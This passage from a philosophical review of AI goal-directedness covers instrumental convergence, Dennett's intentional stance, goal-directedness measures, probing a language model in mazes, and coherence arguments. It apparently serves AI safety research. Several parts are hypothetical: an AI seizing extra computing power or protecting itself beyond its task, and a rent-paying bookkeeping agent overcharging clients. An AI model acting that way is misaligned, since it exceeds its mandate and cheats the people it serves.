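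Animats evolved more integrated brains, with a higher Φ, when they faced a harder task that needed more memory: catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 while avoiding sizes 4 and 5. Albantakis suggests that loops allow a network to do the same task with fewer elements. In principle, a network without loops could do any task given enough elements and time, so greater ability may tend to come with integration but does not strictly require it.

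### Borrowed ends and unplanned means

A torpedo has no purposes of its own, but it can sink a ship, as its makers wanted. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains how a machine whose purposes all come from others could also do harm that nobody wanted.

Fourie accepts a version of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, while a bed is for sleeping in only because people made it for that. AI systems are like the bed, since their ends come from design, training and use. But any end has requirements, whoever chose it, and Aristotle called these hypothetical necessities. A house needs bricks and beams, for example, although clay has no natural tendency to become a wall. Similarly, if training rewards an AI system for long-range planning and people then use it where computing power is scarce, it may need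 to get more computing power to do its task, even though no designer asked for that.

Some unplanned behaviour will also come from coincidence. Fourie retells Aristotle's story of a man who goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a quirk of training could combine with an unusual request to produce behaviour nobody intended.

The argument from necessity doesn't show that a system will itself do what its end requires. A bed must be level for people to sleep on it, but a carpenter has to level it. An AI system will meet the requirements of its end by itself only if it can find the means and something leads it to use them. The charity's scaffold met both conditions. Stockfish would also play better with more computing power, but it can only choose chess moves.

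With that step added, Fourie's argument is a good answer to the claim that a machine without a nature of its own must be safe, because it supports instrumental convergence even for ends that belong to someone else. Fourie concludes that people should manage these tendencies rather than expect to remove them like a software bug. One proposed measure is to make systems plan less far ahead, so that they have less need to gather resources or protect themselves. If that works, some systems may have no such need, so the conclusion applies best to long and open-ended jobs.

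### A machine that pays its own way

Suppose a company sets up an AI agent that does bookkeeping for other firms and uses the fees to rent the servers it runs on. If the agent earns too little, the server company shuts it down. The agent's work keeps it running, much as a cell's activity keeps the cell alive.

Most defenders of the organisational account would say that this is not enough, because factories make the agent's chips and technicians replace the ones that fail. Jaeger thinks a program would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, which would take materials far more adaptable than those engineers have now. Animals also depend on outside supplies, but their cells turn food into their own parts, while the agent receives its parts ready-made.

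A group of robots that mined ore, made chips and repaired one another would come much closer to maintaining itself, though it is hard to say exactly when it would qualify. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) treat intrinsic purpose as one dimension among several and doubt that it alone can separate every organism from every possible machine. They also distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints it depends on, from agency, in which it anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. The bookkeeping agent might anticipate a good deal but regenerate almost none of the constraints it depends on.

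Jaeger's point about storage is less decisive than it looks. Clinics freeze human embryos for years, and nobody thinks the people who grow from them lack purposes. A clinic cannot bring back an embryo it has destroyed, though, whereas the company can restore its agent from a copy. But if the company deleted every copy, the agent would be as easy to lose for good as any animal, and it would be odd if deleting backup files gave it purposes it did not have before. If the account is right, beings must have purposes because they make and repair themselves, and not just because they could be lost.

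The bookkeeping agent could be dangerous whichever way that question is decided. It has to pay its rent, and if it looks for the most profitable plan, it may find that overcharging careless clients pays better than honest work. On the organisational account, the purpose behind the overcharging is still the company's, even if nobody there wanted clients to be cheated. This fits Jaeger's view that people are responsible for what these systems do. To predict whether the agent will cheat, the company would still have to find out how it chooses its plans and what it does when a dishonest one would earn more, because knowing whose purpose it serves does not help with that.

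## The view that a goal is a useful description, and attempts to measure goals

The bookkeeping company wants to predict whether its agent will cheat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we attribute goals in order to make such predictions. On his view, something has a goal if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has the goal and will act sensibly to reach it.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett called something an intentional system if people can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He called this method the intentional stance. People who take the physical stance instead work from a thing's materials and the laws of physics, while those who take the design stance assume that it will work as its designer intended. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything that the intentional stance predicts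 is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Dennett therefore requires neither an inner representation of the goal, which Okasha was inclined to require, nor a body that maintains itself.

Suppose a player leaves a queen undefended against the chess program Stockfish. Anyone who knows the rules and assumes that Stockfish wants to win will expect it to take the queen, and will nearly always be right. Nobody could predict the move from the currents in the computer's circuits, and tracing the program by hand would take far too long.

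The same assumption leads to wrong predictions outside the game, since Stockfish doesn't try to stop an operator from closing it when it is winning. A careful user of the intentional stance would attribute a narrower desire to it, such as finding the strongest move in whatever position it receives. Dennett's view is therefore stricter than it may sound, because attributing a goal that fits some of a system's behaviour can still lead to bad predictions about the rest.

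Treating a goal as a useful description does seem to make goals depend on who is looking. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics and never need to think of people as having beliefs. He denies that people would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, because the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance reveals. For example, they could calculate that a woman will take the 8:15 train, and that she will phone for a taxi if it does not come, without noticing that both are ways of getting to the same meeting. Okasha suspected that people project goals onto nature, but Dennett could reply that a projection which keeps predicting correctly reflects a real pattern.

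Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for a reason to prefer this kind of description. Dennett allows that even a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. Bennett compares it with an animal that seeks food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. He doubts that physiology would reveal anything that these activities share and others lack, so "it wants food" groups them in a way that a mechanical description would not. A description of the thermostat's switch, by contrast, already covers every case. The agent that moved the invoices is more like the animal, since checking dates and asking for disk space have little in common except that both help to complete the records.

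### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of the same behaviour. On the "device" explanation, the system follows a rule that assigns an action to each input. On the "agent" explanation, it has a goal and mostly chooses actions that serve it. If the two explanations start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

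P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is the probability that an agent would behave this way, averaged over the goals it might have. P(behaviour | device) is the probability that a device would behave this way, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves plays well even without searching ahead, so in one sense it only reacts to the board. But a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers,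 whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. If it was an agent, it knew the maze and headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent explanation by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon.

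The triangle could count as an agent even when it was inefficient. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36, and the odds in favour of an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a triangle following a simple rule was unlikely to end up there. On a further run the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turn back for another. The agent explanation did well on that run only after the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

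These odds depend on which goals and rules the researchers included. They listed four goals, one for each balloon. A night watchman walking in circles would be classified as a device, because patrolling is not on the list. Random movement was rated 92 per cent likely to be a device, although no rule explained it well, because the calculation had to divide all the probability between two poor explanations.

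The choice of observer also matters. In the most general version of the method, a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs start with a higher probability. But a program can include instructions for planning towards a goal, so anything with a short description as an agent also has a fairly short one as a device, and the extra length does not grow as the behaviour continues. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program needs to run, which lowers the starting probability of the device explanation again. An observer with unlimited computing power, like Dennett's Martians, would have much less reason to distinguish agents from devices.

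### A mouse and its cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that does without a rival device explanation. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

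MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the system's actual policy, and the sum runs over its decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, d is what it chooses, and n is the number of options it has. E is the average over what the system actually does. The policies π′ are the predictions that the supposed goal allows, one for each level of success, and each is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. Because every level is included, a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. The randomness keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.

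Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left and the right. The mouse can smell which, and it goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. Let the utility function give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The possible predictions are then that the mouse will go towards the cheese with some probability q, and the best of them has q = 0.9. On average, the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice is

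0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33

A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. The difference, about 0.37 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

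The score can be read as an amount of evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in nine runs out of ten, the best prediction based on wanting cheese makes that record about 40 times as probable as chance does. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they give the observer more choices to predict.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese that often is no more likely to be an accident than seeking it, and they note that a minus sign would distinguish the two cases. Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect.

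They also tested the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the traveller towards it. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they enlarged the goal to four squares in each direction, the best policy scored 18.9, because more policies reach a larger goal and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. They then used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the second policy, and the score rose to 35.4. The traveller always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its route better than its actual goal did.

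The measure can also understate a goal, depending on the kind of mistakes the system makes. A traveller that made a random move a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for its real goal and 26.1 for the goal that fitted best. This is probably because the formula assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this traveller was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

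### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider the maze with the cheese removed, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition, as it stands, makes every agent goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

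This objection does not undermine the measure. In a maze without cheese, every policy achieves the same result, so the only prediction left is random behaviour, and every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because none of the behaviour is evidence of a goal. The same answer applies to their example of a maze in which every direction leads into a black hole.

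A better version of the objection is that a score of zero can be too low. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the empty maze for cheese, just as a salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up, and still score zero for cheese. Researchers could fix this by testing the mouse in mazes that contain cheese, or by measuring how strongly it heads for places where cheese usually is. Either way, they would have to guess what the mouse was looking for before they could measure its goal-directedness.

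Their next objection is that a goal can be specified more or less finely. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a single maze never separates these goals, they all predict the same movements and receive the same score, so the measure cannot distinguish them. The highest score can even go to the wrong goal, as it did in the search that ranked the nearest squares above the real goal. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the situation, for example by offering cream cheese or feeding the mouse first, much as psychologists made a rat's sugar worthless. But there will always be finer distinctions that they have not tested.

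MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings, and that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the words it produces would be uninformative. They recommend treating a score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of outcomes provides, and a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong outcomes.

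One of their theorems bears on the difference between terminal and instrumental goals. If an agent can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer who cannot wait a week can therefore use the score for tomorrow as an upper bound on the score for next week. But a high score for tomorrow does not show whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake, which matters a great deal for predicting what it will do the day after.

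The last objection concerns a maze with two mice. They compete to reach the cheese first, and each can smell it and watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Whether a move is sensible therefore depends on how the other mouse reasons. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal diagram then contains loops, which MacDermott and colleagues' method does not allow. Other methods look for strategies that are best responses to each other, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

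This problem is smaller if the second mouse has settled habits. An observer can then treat it as part of the surroundings and separate the moves by time so that there are no causal loops. The score would describe how the first mouse behaves against that particular rival. If both mice keep adapting to each other, the observer has to assume something about how far ahead they think, and different assumptions will give different scores. AI agents that negotiate with each other would raise the same difficulty.

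Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model the observer has chosen. They are right that nobody can identify *the* goal of a mouse without making further choices. But once someone has chosen the maze, the outcome and the mouse, the 0.37 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Dennett could accept all of this, because he never thought the patterns were visible without the stance. The disagreement is partly about whether "objective" means independent of every choice of description, and few measurements of behaviour would meet that standard.

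### Unwilling or unable

A hungry mouse with a blocked nose would reach the cheese half the time and score zero. A low score can therefore mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese or that it cannot find it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

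GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Random towers average 15 centimetres and the best possible ones about 17.5. If the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow it to average 17, and its towers actually average 16.5, it has achieved 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random towers, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that was worse at measuring could score 1 with shorter towers if it made full use of the skill it had.

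To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of one block from readings with a typical error of 10 per cent, with no limit on the number of readings. They recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the model built lower towers than this simulated builder, it was measuring less carefully than it could.

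The other tasks worked similarly. In one, the model had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which required it to generate and compare possible arrangements. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared among the messages. A final task combined all of these with the noisy readings.

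Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top two seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure of. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so their scores were lower. A forum post, *GDM paper*, puts the two leading models above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent, and points out that this leaves little room to tell whether later models are more goal-directed.

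The usual failure was taking too few readings. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. It did not build the best towers available.

A long conversation can make a model less accurate, which might have explained the result. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the steps themselves, so conversation length was not the main cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

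The formula cannot establish that this is laziness, because knowing when one has measured enough, with other work still to do, is itself a skill. If Everitt and colleagues had tested that skill separately, some of what they count as a lack of goal-directedness might have turned out to be a lack of ability. They looked through the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always knew how to approach the whole task, which makes a lack of ability less likely but does not rule it out.

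They also suggest that the models may have been pursuing another aim. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and an agent that had learned to do so would take fewer readings to finish sooner. The experiment measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. An AI with a strong purpose of its own could score badly because towers were irrelevant to that purpose, or well because seeming helpful served it.

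Even so, these results are some of the better evidence that capability and goal-directedness can vary separately in language models. The models ranked in roughly the same order on this measure from task to task, and their ranking did not closely follow their skill at the separate parts of the tasks. The finding is modest, since the study tested only eight models in one world of blocks. It also concerns how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned goal, so it is little evidence about whether abilities bring goals with them.

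### Inside a maze-runner

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goal when its behaviour leaves the goal uncertain. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, and a mouse searching for cheese may represent only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. The program did no better than chance. However, networks can have very different weights and still do the same thing, and a researcher who studies one network can instead record its activations, the numbers it computes while working on a particular problem.

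Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a full text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to dense networks of walls.

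The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes got larger or had more walls. On open floors every move was on a shortest route to the goal, but in the densest mazes only two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was not just relying on a habit such as moving right and down, which might have looked like goal-directedness if the goal had usually been in the bottom right corner.

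Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves in these mazes were optimal, and it nearly always reached the goal. Of the few moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

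Removing the door makes the key worthless, as in the devaluation test on rats. The model then mostly left the key alone, so it had usually fetched the key to open the door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it was still somewhat drawn to the key because it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and the instructions did not always suppress this association. On Dennett's view, one could say that the model wanted to reach the goal square and slightly liked keys, since that predicts its moves better than assuming it wanted only to reach the square.

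They trained small networks called probes to predict the contents of the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls. A simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums of the activations, was right about 39 per cent of the time on mazes where the best one reached 76 per cent.

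This rough map offers another way to tell a missing goal from a missing ability. If the model's map misplaces the goal, a move in the wrong direction may still be directed at it. Arghal and colleagues found that about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probe recovered, so many of the errors could come from a poor map.

That figure should be treated with caution, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some of the agreement could be luck. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered one, with about 87 per cent of moves optimal in the real maze and 82 per cent in the recovered one. If the probe had recovered exactly what the model believed, one would expect the recovered maze to predict better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to forcing a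 single location for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate locations, the recovered maps did better than the real maze, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best probe predicted the next move 42 per cent of the time before the model began reasoning in text, and 66 per cent of the time after it had finished and was about to act. The earlier activations contained more about the later moves, and a probe could predict the first five in the right order 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but that is easy to beat because a route through a maze often continues in the same direction for several steps.

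The map is information about the task. A person can know where a building's exit is without wanting to leave, and a model that only described mazes for people would need much the same map. The plan is closer to a goal because it concerns what the agent will do. But the same plan could serve several goals, since the steps towards the exit might also lead to a key beside it. A plan shows where the agent is going, but a goal should also help explain what the agent would do if its way were blocked.

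It is uncertain whether these states even influence the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues took the model's activations from a version of the maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and copied them into its run on the original maze to see whether it would change direction. Copying a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the words that described the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is not very different from showing it another maze. The probes may therefore have recovered information that the model carries but does not use at those points.

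Dennett would not count this as evidence against the model having a goal, because for him only successful prediction matters. For Okasha, a goal is an inner representation that helps to produce behaviour. To show that the model has a goal in this sense, researchers would have to find something inside it that they could change so that it headed for a different square while its map of the maze stayed the same. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using such interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

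In these mazes, such a search would probably lead back to the prompt, which included the instruction to reach the goal square. To find a goal that came from somewhere else, researchers would need cases in which the model does something its instructions do not explain. The model's movement toward the useless key is a small example, but Arghal and colleagues did not look for its cause inside the model.

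## Whether consistent choice requires a goal

The coherence argument, an influential argument about AI, holds that any sufficiently capable agent will end up looking as though it has a goal, whatever its makers intended. An agent whose choices conflict with one another will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. According to the argument, a capable agent would avoid such losses, and to avoid all of them it must choose as if it were maximising a single utility function. Unlike the argument from long tasks, this one uses a theorem.

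### Paying to go in circles

Suppose the bookkeeping agent can rent any of three servers, which it compares on speed, storage and reliability.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | C | B | A |
| Storage | B | A | C |
| Reliability | A | C | B |

An AI agent might compare servers on speed, storage and reliability, prefer whichever of two servers is better on at least two of these, and pay $10 to move to a server it prefers. If B beats A on speed and storage, C beats B on speed and reliability, and A beats C on storage and reliability, the agent would pay $30 to move from A to B to C and back to A.

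The agent starts on server A with $1,000. A broker offers to move it to B for $10, then to C for $10, then back to A for another $10. It accepts each offer and ends up on A again with $970. After 33 rounds, it is still on A and has $10 left.

Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such cases to test supposed requirements of rationality. An agent fails the test if it would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew beforehand which choices it would face. This foreknowledge matters because if the bookkeeping agent did not expect the later offers, it might have lost money only because it was badly informed.

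### What the theorem proves

No utility function could produce this circle, because B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions, which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states in plain words. The conditions concern lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability.

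- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in cycles.
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it gave each outcome a number and preferred the lottery with the higher average. For example, let a complete transfer of the invoices count as 1 and no transfer as 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a certain half-transfer and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the whole and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. The half-transfer then counts as 0.7, and this value helps determine the agent's other choices. An 80 per cent chance of half and a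 20 per cent chance of the whole averages 0.76, so the agent must prefer it to a 75 per cent chance of the whole and a 25 per cent chance of nothing.

The theorem describes agents that meet its conditions, but a further argument is needed to show that capable agents will meet them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known statement of the case, begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. Money pumps offer one answer, because an agent that departs from expected utility can be led through a series of trades that lose it money. Levine adds that competition may, over time, select for agents without inconsistencies that others can exploit.

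The philosopher Adam Bales examined this reasoning in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. According to Harris's *Summary*, the argument needs three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales concludes that the argument fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps to show how to model advanced AI. Other critics had already attacked the claim about prediction in 2018 and the claim about exploitation in 2023.

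### A robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the 2018 criticism. He pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches its left or right arm at each moment, following a list of random numbers. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the robot's next action, and π its policy. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

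and add up the results over time. Suppose the robot runs for three moments and its list makes it twitch left, right, right. That sequence scores 3. Each of the seven other possible sequences departs from the list at least once, so none scores more than 2. The robot has maximised its utility perfectly. (If a different twitch would keep the robot running for longer, it might earn extra points later. Giving it 0 for every moment after its first departure from the policy removes this problem.)

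The same trick can make the bookkeeping agent's choices consistent, since it may have wanted to go from A to B to C and back, and thought the trip worth $30. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), which sets out Shah's argument before answering it, gives the example of an airline boasting that it money-pumped a tourist who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

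*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses Shah's argument that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, since all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function doesn't make a system dangerous either, since the twitching robot gathers no resources and does not resist being switched off. Shah expected that an AI with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because any function its makers could write down would have to be fairly simple. That expectation depends on how people might build the system and doesn't follow from the theorem.

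The trick works because U ranks whole histories. If only the agent's server and remaining money count, going round the circle is a loss. The theorem therefore excludes no behaviour until someone restricts what the preferences may be about. One contributor to the online discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic* makes a similar point about efficiency. Any system is perfectly efficient by some objective invented to fit it, but not every system is efficient with money, energy or other things people care about. We therefore need to specify what a choice might waste before we can call it wasteful.

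Training might supply the restriction. If a system's score in training depends on results, going in circles will lower the score, so training will tend to remove any preference for it. Levine notes that reinforcement learning explicitly encodes an objective, though the trained agent often does not adopt it as its own. Shah could accept this. Training would then be the reason to expect a goal, and the theorem would add only that a consistent goal can be written as a utility function.

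### From weak goals to strong ones

Grace thought Shah had answered a question about logic, when the important question was about probability. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out any. She also argued that a system's consistency depends on the preferences that produce its behaviour, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. Her analogy is two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement.

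Her more practical example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that its user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than $5 would have bought, and wastes $52 a year. One could say that the program wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently from one deal to the next, it has a reason to change.

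Grace thought the change could come from the agent itself, from the people or selection process that produced it, or from competition with more consistent agents. She expected a corrected agent to resemble the old one. If it used to be indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it would be more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. But it would no longer work against itself, so it would push more strongly toward the outcomes it already tended to favor. Pressure to remove waste could therefore make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed.

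The two then discussed her post, which narrowed the dispute considerably. Grace suggested that a system "weakly has goals" if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and "strongly has goals" if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that her argument made sense for the step from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He had been arguing against the idea that anything intelligent enough must care about something. He called the step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals" a relatively weak one in the case for AI risk, and thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, cared about anything. Grace thought the pressure probably did not exist for systems with no goals. She summarised the state of the question in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and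 Shah approved the summary.

### Who notices the waste

An agent that compares only two servers at a time will never notice that it is going in circles, because every switch is an improvement by its own rule. To see the loss, it would have to keep a record of its switches and care about the total cost. Even then, it is not obvious what it should do, because the record would show both a $30 loss and three switches that were improvements by its rule. Grace was unsure whether a truly inconsistent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

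The company that owns the agent is more likely to notice, because it can read the bills. But the correction then serves the company's preferences, and the company may want to correct even a perfectly consistent agent. In one of Grace's examples, an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays. If its user refuses to pay $13 for a ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the user has a reason to change it. This pressure makes an AI fit its user's preferences without necessarily giving it stronger preferences of its own.

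Competition puts strong pressure on an agent to be consistent only if its inconsistency wastes a lot or somebody keeps offering it bad trades. An agent that earns $3,000 a month and goes round the circle once loses 1 per cent of that, and it could still beat a rival that wastes nothing but is slightly worse at bookkeeping. Grace points out that humans have not become consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. Real systems will probably be only roughly consistent too, and the contributor who discussed efficiency knew of no theorem about approximate coherence, so it is unclear how closely an agent that wastes only a little must resemble a maximiser.

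The company also has a choice of repairs. It could have the agent give each server a score out of 100 and rent the one with the highest. The agent would then have a proper ranking and get good servers more reliably, as we would expect from Grace's argument. Or the company could forbid the agent to return to a server it had left. That would end the repeated losses, but the agent would end up on C with $980, when it would rather have stayed on A with $1,000. The company could also make the agent indifferent between the three servers. It would then keep server A and all its money, whatever trades a broker offered.

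So a system can become consistent by dropping preferences. Even an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Grace thought that reform would rarely produce such an agent. She is probably right about useful preferences, since a company that needs a fast server will want an agent that cares about speed. But some conflicting urges are useless. A developer who found that a model slightly liked keys would try to train the liking away rather than decide how much keys should count against reaching the goal square.

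Even the agent that scores its servers has only become better at choosing servers. The repair doesn't make it care about next year or about anything else the company does. The pressure Grace describes can make an agent better at pursuing an aim it already has, but a broader aim would have to come from somewhere else.

### Preferences with gaps

Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The closest, the Complete Class Theorem, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

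Thornley doubts the completeness condition. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if it gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

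This agent can be money-pumped too. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, which it likes no less, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But its preferences did not require either swap, and Thornley proposes a policy that would have prevented the loss. Under this policy, the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It would therefore refuse the egg alone after giving up the egg and the dollar.

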